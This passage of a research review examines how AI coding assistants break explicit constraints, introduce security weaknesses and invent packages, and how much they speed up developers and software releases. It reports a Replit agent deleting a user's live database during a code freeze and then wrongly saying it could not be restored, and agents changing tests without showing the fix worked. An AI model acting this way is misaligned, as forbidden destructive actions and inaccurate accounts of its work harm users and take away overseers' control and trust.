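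The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't properly solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality. Only some of these rejections involve broken constraints. The quality category includes code that ignored a project's standards, but also code that a reviewer found too long. A change that doesn't solve the problem has an ordinary bug that the tests missed.

The study favoured the models because maintainers ignored missing tests, which would normally be a reason to reject a change. But it also put them at a disadvantage because each agent had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

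Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. METR looked for such cases among 27 issues and found one, so this error probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

Passing the tests isn't enough, partly because maintainers have other priorities. *Change And Cover* (2026) cites a survey of more than 700 maintainers in which code style and technical fit were among the most important factors in accepting a change. If failures on these points lengthen reviews across a firm, people who never used the assistant spend some of that extra time.

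Review doesn't catch everything either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for performance problems, where the main requirement is to make the software faster or less resource-intensive. Agents changed tests in more than a third of the fixes, but only one fix in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged fixes with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show any improvement. Fixes with tests were not detectably more likely to be merged. The fixes may still have worked, but one that didn't could have passed the same tests and reached users.

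### Security weaknesses nobody asked the model to avoid

Finding a security weakness late is risky because an attacker may find it first. But many weaknesses don't break any stated constraint. In the registration example from CIFE, the model broke a stated constraint by storing plain passwords when the developer had asked for bcrypt hashes. If the developer had asked only for a way to register users, the same code would have been just as dangerous without breaking a stated constraint.

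A developer can find a broken constraint by comparing the code with the request. If the request never mentioned a weakness, that comparison can't reveal it, so someone has to add the requirement to the request or run a tool that looks for known weaknesses.

Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, studied mostly weaknesses of the second kind. They collected 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations containing code, from April 2023 to May 2024, and searched the code with a scanner that recognizes insecure patterns. Apart from slow regexes, these were the main findings:

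| Weakness | Possible harm | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated hashing or encryption | Attackers can recover or forge protected data | 54 of 264 conversations using hash functions |
| Unsafe database queries | Attackers can insert their own database commands | 61 of 970 conversations with database code |
| Risky memory functions | Input can overwrite other parts of memory | About 15% of C and C++ programs |
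| Loading stored objects without checks | Attackers can run their own code | 30 Java programs |
| Predictable random numbers | Attackers can guess passwords or keys | 17 of 3,032 conversations using random numbers |

The figures are approximate. The paper gives the rate for database queries as 3.93%, but 61 of 970 is 6.3%. The scanner also flags risky memory functions even where the surrounding code makes them safe, and it misses other kinds of memory error.

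The models also invented software packages. Of 1,984 Python packages named in the code, 285 (14%) did not exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under such a name and wait for someone to install it. The researchers read the English conversations that mentioned invented packages and found no user who suspected they were fake.

Users rarely asked for secure code. Among 1,214 English conversations with flagged code, the researchers' classifier found only six follow-up requests about security. The results therefore mostly show how models write code when nobody mentions security, not how often they ignore a security requirement. In CIFE, though, security was among the areas where models had the most trouble following explicit constraints.

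Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested whether prompts could make the code more secure, by giving 1,126 of the original requests to five newer models. Telling a model to act as a security researcher did not consistently lower the average severity of the weaknesses in its code. Giving it a scanner's findings lowered the average for most of the models. This fits the earlier evidence that exact feedback helps agents, since a list of specific faults is easier to act on than a role. But average severity can rise when a model removes only its mild weaknesses, so it doesn't show which prompt produced the safest code.

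More recent models also produce such weaknesses, often predictably. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, write 1,050 programs, mostly web applications. The researchers ran two scanners on the code and recorded which weaknesses each model tended to produce with each visible feature. For example, Claude's login pages often used predictable random numbers, and its checkout pages often had no limit on how many requests a visitor could send.

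The researchers then used these records to predict weaknesses in new applications from their visible features alone. With one scanner, at least one prediction was right for 69% of applications, compared with 10% for the same number of random guesses. With the other, the figures were 73% and 20%. The predictions often worked even for kinds of application that the researchers had left out of the records. Some weaknesses also returned when the researchers reworded the request. Recurrence scores ranged from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer.

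Because of this repetition, a firm that builds ten applications with the same model may get the same weakness in all ten, and an attacker who knows the model can guess where to look. But the firm can also write one check for that weakness and run it on all ten.

A manual check of a sample confirmed 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's as insecure patterns, though an attacker may not be able to reach some of them. The counts also don't show whether programmers without an assistant would have written safer code.

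### The next developer's time

Broken constraints could also slow later work by making code harder to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI.

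The new developers took a median of 136 minutes with AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with the other code. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.56), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. An automated measure of code quality showed no significant difference either.

This is useful evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is always harder for the next developer to maintain. It gives no reason to add a fixed amount of maintenance time to every task in the break-even calculation. But the experiment can't rule out a moderate slowdown or speedup, because completion times varied so much.

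The result is also limited in scope. Participants used the assistants of late 2024, mainly for completing code and answering questions, and none gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. They worked on a single small application, and only about a third of the people assigned to each phase finished it. The developers who used AI in the first phase had said they preferred working with it, so they may have been better than average at catching its mistakes. The time needed to add one feature also would not reveal every broken constraint. A missing security check, for instance, might not slow the next developer.

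### A deleted database

One of the best-known cases of an agent breaking an explicit instruction happened in July 2025, when an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a user's live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was also under a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system.

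Most details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and violated his instructions. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the database. He tried anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently or spent a long time rebuilding it. How much he lost therefore depended on both the original violation and whether he checked what the agent told him.

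A day after resuming work, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze. By his account, the agent broke it within seconds, and he concluded that the service had no way to enforce one. Close supervision may not be enough protection either, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. In a case covered by TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted that many files in under two minutes.

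Masad announced that Replit would automatically keep development and live databases separate, make it easier to restore earlier versions, and offer a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Separate databases make a violation less likely to reach live data, and if one does, easier restoration reduces the work of repairing the damage.

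## Do coding assistants make developers faster?

The break-even calculation starts from the time an assistant saves on a typical task. Researchers have measured effects ranging from 56% less time to 19% more. Part of this range may be due to changes in the tools, from code completion in 2022 to chat assistants and then coding agents.

### Code completion

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with GitHub Copilot from May and June 2022, when Copilot was a completion tool. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them access. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed 12 tests, which they could see from the start. Pay rose with speed, from $20 for taking more than two and a half hours to $160 for finishing in under 30 minutes.

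Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took an average of 71 minutes to write the server with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

The task suited the tool because it was small, needed almost no existing code, and probably resembled many programs in the model's training data. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub, which sells Copilot, and a third worked at its parent company, Microsoft. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that every later study extending the work to a broader population has produced a smaller figure.

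Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied Copilot in ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers access before the others. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week:

| Company | Start | Developers | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
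|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 points |
| Accenture | July 2023 | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 points |
| Unnamed manufacturer | Autumn 2023 | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 points |
| Combined | | 4,867 | +26.1% | 10.3 points |

The combined analysis covers slightly fewer developers than the trials enrolled. A standard error measures how much an estimate is likely to vary by chance. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the combined gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Of the three separate estimates, only Microsoft's is statistically distinguishable from zero.

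Many developers ignored the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. The researchers compared the randomly chosen groups, because comparing users with non-users would have mixed the effect of Copilot with differences between keen and reluctant developers. They then scaled up the difference to allow for people who never tried the tool. For example, if access raises a group's output by 10% and 40% of the group use the tool, the estimated effect on users is 25%.

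Another trial, at Accenture, ended when the company laid off 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

Less experienced developers seemed to benefit more. At Microsoft, the gain was 39% for recent hires versus 13% for developers who had been there longer, and 40% for junior staff versus 7% for senior staff. But these differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21 and *p* = 0.13).

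### Chat assistants and larger tasks

By 2024, assistants could also discuss code. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers did one complex task, either with three AI features (code completion, chat and a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings) or without them. Engineers with AI took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide. Borg and colleagues report that the effect was not significant after adjusting for the engineers' proficiency and familiarity with the task, and that senior engineers were faster with AI than junior ones, which differs from the pattern in the Copilot trials.

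Borg and colleagues describe a larger effect at ANZ Bank. In a six-week experiment with about 100 participants, those using Copilot finished Python exercises 42% faster on average.

A maintainability experiment also measured speed on a larger task. In the first group of developers, who built a new feature, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. This result is observational because the developers chose whether to use AI. The estimated time saving for habitual AI users was 55.9%, but people who gain a lot from AI are also more likely to use it habitually.

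### Experienced developers in familiar code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI tools slowed developers down. Researchers at METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

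Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer described the task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for review.
4. The developer made any changes the reviewer wanted, then reported the time spent before and after review.

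The researchers randomized tasks rather than people, so every developer worked both with and without AI. This meant that a few unusually fast developers couldn't distort the comparison by ending up in one group. The researchers also fixed the tasks before randomizing them, so nobody could look more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces, which is possible when researchers measure output by counting pull requests.

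On tasks where the coin flip allowed AI, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These tasks took 19% longer than those where AI was not allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that. AI use was optional, and developers didn't use it in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed.

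### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had actually increased it by about 19%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, but the trial didn't test this explanation.

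People sometimes underestimate the benefit. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, participants with Copilot guessed on average that it had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured effect. But participants without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave the same average guess, so the guesses may reflect what people expected of AI more than what happened while they worked.

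### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too much confidence in AI | Developers expected a saving and still believed in it afterwards |
| Familiarity with the project | The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew better |
| Large, complex projects | Developers said AI did worse in them |
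| Unreliable output | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of AI generations, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code |
| Unwritten knowledge | Developers said AI didn't use context that they took for granted |

Screen recordings show some of the time that unreliable output takes up. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written, and another 4% waiting for it. In a task that took 119 minutes, that would be about 11 minutes of checking and fixing and 5 minutes of waiting, which together make up most of the 19 minutes lost. But AI also reduced the share of time that developers spent writing code and looking things up, so checking alone can't explain the slowdown.

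The usable recordings cover only 74 tasks, and the researchers call their analysis of them speculative. They found evidence against some simpler explanations for the slowdown, such as outdated models or developers secretly using AI when it was forbidden. It is less clear whether inexperience with the tools mattered. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not, but most developers in the study had at most tens of hours of practice with it by the end.

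### Agents and missing tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe a second trial, which began in August 2025. It included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, some of them from smaller and newer projects. They did more than 800 tasks at a time when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. The table shows how AI changed the time per task:

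| Trial | Developers | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but neither rules out a small slowdown. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI would help most.

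Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and more developers than before were unwilling to do so. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the trial less attractive. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

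Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. METR's statistical method gives a long task less weight than this sum does, but the bias is in the same direction.

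Unfinished tasks may add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the measured average time without AI was too short.

Some of this selection was already happening in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The measured slowdown may therefore not apply to the tasks where developers wanted AI most.

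Agents also make it unclear what "time spent on a task" means. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something else during the 40 minutes that the agent runs. If the task would take 45 minutes by hand, using the agent takes 11% longer from start to finish but 78% less of the developer's time. A developer who runs several agents at once has to partly guess how much of each hour went to each task. METR thinks this problem is less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

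Based on conversations with participants, METR believes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. However, a reanalysis can't recover data on tasks that developers didn't submit.

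### Measurements since the second trial

Surveys can ask about productivity without requiring people to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave a lower median estimate, saying they produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on how the question was worded.

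A speedup can overstate the value AI adds, because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. That is a tenfold speedup, but if the dashboard was never worth ten hours, AI didn't save nine hours of useful work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* makes a similar distinction between AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on value.

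The survey answers may also be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

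METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot experiment that avoids several of these problems. All participants had the same task of making a model-training script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and counted only hours of active human work, not time when only the AI was running. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

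Nobody had to work without AI, which removes a major reason for refusing to take part. But the result measures the gain from a better model, so it doesn't show how much either model speeds up work compared with using no AI. It also comes from a single task that is easy to score, and METR published it as a note with less review than its full reports.

Evidence from daily work also points to gains. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's early 2026 rollout of the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that, in a field study at Microsoft, developers who adopted these agents had sustained increases in merged pull requests. Unlike the Copilot trials, the field study shows only an association between adopting the agents and merging more pull requests.

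Epoch AI looked at OpenAI's public Codex repository and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those times, and a large change isn't necessarily valuable.

### Why the results differ

The studies with the best-known results differed more in the surrounding code than in the length of the tasks. Peng and colleagues' freelancers started from a nearly empty file, while the open-source developers in METR's first trial had to fit their changes into a very large project with strict standards. The freelancers' web server took 161 minutes without AI, and METR's tasks averaged about two hours, so task length doesn't explain the difference in results.

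How much an assistant helps probably also depends on how well the developer knows the code. A developer who has worked on a project for five years often knows what to change and has little to learn from an assistant. This fits the larger slowdown on familiar tasks in METR's first trial and the smaller gains among long-serving staff at Microsoft. The Google result doesn't fit, but it concerns seniority, which isn't the same as knowing a particular piece of code.

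Developers saved time in 2022 and lost it in early 2025, even though the models had improved in between, so better tools can't explain that change. Better tools could explain some of the change between METR's two trials, but the pay and the selection of tasks also changed. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) argues that the productivity studies it reviews all tested completion or chat tools. METR's first trial is a partial exception, because developers used Cursor's agent or chat on most tasks where they were allowed to use AI. Still, none of the trials reliably compares working with late-2026 agents to working without AI.

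The outcome measures also differ. A 26% rise in completed pull requests is equivalent to 21% less time for each one if developers work the same hours and the pull requests stay the same size, but neither condition is certain. Developers may also spend the time they save on meetings or design.

Finally, the trials differ in when they count a task as finished. Peng and colleagues stopped timing when the code first passed 12 tests. METR's first trial also included the time spent on changes that reviewers requested. An assistant that quickly writes code that passes its tests but breaks the project's rules would look much better by the first standard than by the second.

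### Speed and broken constraints

None of these trials with professional developers counted broken constraints. Peng and colleagues say they did not examine code quality. Cui and colleagues recorded whether code compiled, though code that compiles can still break constraints. They found that the share of successful builds fell by 17% at Accenture but barely changed at Microsoft.

The times measured in METR's first trial include some of the time spent on violations, because developers had to repair whatever reviewers caught. Review time and the quality of the pull requests were similar with and without AI. However, the researchers didn't check the finished code against a list of requirements, and a violation that the reviewer missed added nothing to the measured time. In the second trial, some developers said that the code quality, documentation or tests they produced for a task depended on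 whether they could use AI, so a difference in time may partly reflect a difference in the work they produced.

Borg and colleagues describe an experiment by Weber and colleagues in which 24 participants completed more requirements per minute with AI than without it. That measure combines speed with compliance, so it could rise if people worked faster but left more requirements unmet.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) scored compliance separately from time. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe within 50 minutes, and randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. They then used a language model to check each game against 15 rules. One rule required the page to be centered, and another required the centering to be done in CSS, the language for styling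 web pages. A test of the page's appearance would miss violations of the second rule, which constrains the method.

Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But the score counts constraints and ordinary functional requirements together, so it doesn't show whether the agent helped with both. The agent used GPT-4.1, an older model, and the comparison group had some AI help too.

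The students with the agent also understood their code less well, scoring much lower on questions about it. When they later had to extend the code using the limited chatbot, they did only slightly better than the other group, and they did worse after the researchers adjusted for how complete the first version was. Weaker understanding could make it harder to notice a broken constraint during review, but the experiment didn't test that.

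## Do faster developers release more software?

Before users get a piece of software, someone has to decide what it should do, write the code, review it, test it and release it. Writing the code faster speeds up only one of these steps. Two large studies from 2026 followed work from the first lines of code to the finished product. Both found that coding agents increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software.

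### Firms before and after adoption

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' activity. The August version of their paper covers about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including commits and pull requests on GitHub, calendar meetings, and progress on tasks tracked in Jira. Jellyfish also records the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers distinguish agents from earlier tools that only complete code or answer questions in a chat.

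Chen and Stratton separated the tools' effect from other changes over the same period by using a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting the tools at different times. Suppose firm A adopts agents in March and firm B in November. Between February and October, A's commits rise from 100 to 130 a week and B's from 100 to 110. B had no agents yet, so its rise of 10 is an estimate of how much A's commits would have risen without them. The estimated effect of agents is therefore 20 commits a week. The study combines comparisons like this across all its firms.

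The design assumes that early and late adopters would have developed similarly without the tools. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because the time firms spend on security checks, legal approval and pilots varies widely, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast the firms are growing. The assumption would fail if, for example, firms tended to adopt agents just as they began an ambitious project.

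| Outcome | Completion and chat tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Resolved Jira epics | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

The last two rows measure finished work. A team resolves an issue once the code is in use, and an epic is a whole project or feature. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%, so finished work may have risen modestly, but not in proportion to the extra code. The researchers also predicted how long each issue should take an engineer and found no change in the average, which suggests that a gain wasn't hidden by issues getting bigger.

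These averages cover whole firms, including people who never used the tools, so the effect on individual users is probably larger. The 23% rise in pull requests is still close to the 26% that Cui and colleagues estimated for Copilot users in their trials.

Employment didn't change detectably either. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce and of more than 13.8% in its active engineers, so a firm with 100 engineers could still have lost a dozen. A net effect near zero can also result from changes that offset each other. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) points out that coding tools can affect how much software a firm produces, who does which tasks, and how productive people are at the tasks they already had.

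### More code waiting for review

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work mainly to code review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, reports that with agents, average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to 25%.

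For every 100 pull requests a firm had before adoption, it has 123 afterwards. Reviewers used to pass 87 of the 100 without asking for changes, and they now pass about 92 of the 123. By this rough calculation, the number passed without changes has risen by only 6%. Most of the others are presumably merged after revision, but each revision takes more of the developer's time and usually more of the reviewer's.

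A newer version of the paper, from November 2026, covers 655 firms with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that version's main results. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the researchers call the last result borderline. Finished work may therefore have begun to grow noticeably, but still by much less than pull requests.

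In the newer version, the researchers also estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without reading it, but withdrew that claim after seeing these results. Woodruff now sees the slowdown as a sign that review is working, because reviewers catch problems that would otherwise reach users. That may be right, but a count of bug reports doesn't show how serious the bugs were, and the paper has no data on outages.

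### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed individual developers instead of firms. The three economists, from MIT and the Wharton School, combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. The study covers more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work alone and submit their own pull requests.

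The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. A match from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. They then measured how much more each adopter's output had grown than the match's output, relative to what each produced before. The table gives the results for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

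| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

The last column counts only what the agents submitted themselves, and agents can't publish releases. The researchers add the columns to estimate the effect of using all three generations. By that estimate, commits rise by about 180%, but releases by only 30%.

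The very large percentages at the top are averages of each person's percentage change, so they can overstate the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The effect was largest for people who had done little before. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers raised their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. AI also tends to write longer code, which inflates the number of lines without adding anything useful.

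The release figures come from a much smaller group, because a percentage change can't be calculated for someone who had published no releases before. Among Claude Code adopters, for example, the result for lines of code includes about 17,200 developers, but the result for releases includes only 2,800. Part of the decline down the table could therefore come from comparing different people, although the researchers found the same pattern at all levels of previous activity. The gain in releases also depended on the tool, at 29% for Claude Code adopters and close to zero for adopters of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent.

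Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. To estimate the resulting bias, the researchers repeated the analysis for Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% after people adopted it, far less than the 109% for interactive agents. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so the bias is probably smaller than 23%.

Release counts also don't measure how much each release contains. A project that publishes a new version on the first of every month could put twice as many features into each version without releasing any more often. Chen and Stratton's measure handles this better because it counts tasks, and it shows a similarly small gain.

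### When extra code can't replace human work

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. If the elasticity between code and human effort is high, a team with plenty of code can manage with less review. If it is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. For example, if every pull request needs an hour of a reviewer's time, code that reviewers don't have time to review adds nothing. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is fairly close to fixed proportions.

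In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the output of the earlier stage is multiplied by *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by:

$$G = \left(\theta A^{\rho} + 1 - \theta\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, and *θ* is the share of a very small gain that passes to the next stage. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *σ* = 0.25 and *θ* = 0.75, which make *ρ* equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each later stage gives the third column below, and the last column shows what would happen if code became unlimited:

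| Stage | Measured gain | Gain in the model | Gain with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In this model, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%, hardly more than autocomplete did. With an elasticity of 1, the same increase in code from autocomplete would have raised releases by 33%, and releases could grow without limit as code increased.

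The limit applies only to tools that just help write code. Agents also help prepare commits and pull requests, and their measured effects on those stages are mostly larger than the model predicts from lines of code alone. As AI takes over more of the later work, the bottleneck can move closer to the release or disappear.

The researchers call the model highly stylized and its estimates suggestive. It fits two numbers to five data points and assumes that people don't move from coding to review, but Chen and Stratton's November results indicate that they do. A low elasticity also doesn't show what the remaining human work is. It could be correcting constraint violations, but it could also be designing features or deciding when a product is ready.

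### More apps but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether the extra coding shows up in app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser grew from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. New apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 a month. Releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

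Total use of the new apps did not grow. In the three stores with usage data, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

They conclude that the additional apps mostly don't reach users and haven't improved the match between users and apps. The second conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third. Some of those could suit their users better than earlier apps did, even if nobody spent more time on apps.

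The flat totals also don't show that the new apps are bad, because people have limited time, and search results and recommendations can feature only so many apps. The researchers say they can't tell whether low quality or this competition for attention explains the totals.

### Do broken constraints cause the extra revisions?

The rise in requested changes is what we would expect if agents often break a project's rules, as they did in Truong and colleagues' benchmark. Reviewers who know a project would notice some of these violations. But reviewers also request changes for many other reasons, and neither of the two studies sorted the requests by cause.

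Larger changes are one possible cause, since they give a reviewer more to object to. Jellyfish reports that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average. However, Pipeline Mag reports no significant change in average pull request size after firms adopted agents. Both results could hold if only some pull requests are AI-assisted, or if developers use AI for bigger tasks. In the August figures, code grew by 30% and pull requests by 23%, which implies about 6% more code per pull request. So small an increase seems unlikely to explain why the share that reviewers send back nearly doubled.

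A shortage of reviewers could explain the longer review times even if the code were as good as before. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to approval is proportional to 1/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of their available time that reviewers are busy. If reviewers start out busy 60% of the time and submissions rise by 23%, they become busy 74% of the time and approval takes 53% longer, even though no single review takes more work. The 60% is an assumption, and firms responded by increasing the share of workers who do reviews by 14%. If review capacity grew by the same amount, approval in this example would take only 13% longer.

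Adding reviewers may not help much, because they aren't interchangeable. Woodruff reports that 82.8% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the code. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes to their project, and that this colleague had time to look at them about once a week.

However, a shortage of reviewers would not obviously lead them to request more changes. In the November data, the wait for a review to begin rose by 59.9% and the active review time by 58.5%. This suggests that the queue is longer and each review takes more work, although the active period may include time spent waiting for the developer to respond.

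Firms may also have become stricter about reviewing code. The same junior engineer said that after AI-generated commits caused outages, a new rule required a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. If many firms introduced such rules when they adopted agents, reviewers could be requesting more changes to code that is no worse than before. The staggered design can't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of a rule introduced at the same time. This account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are.

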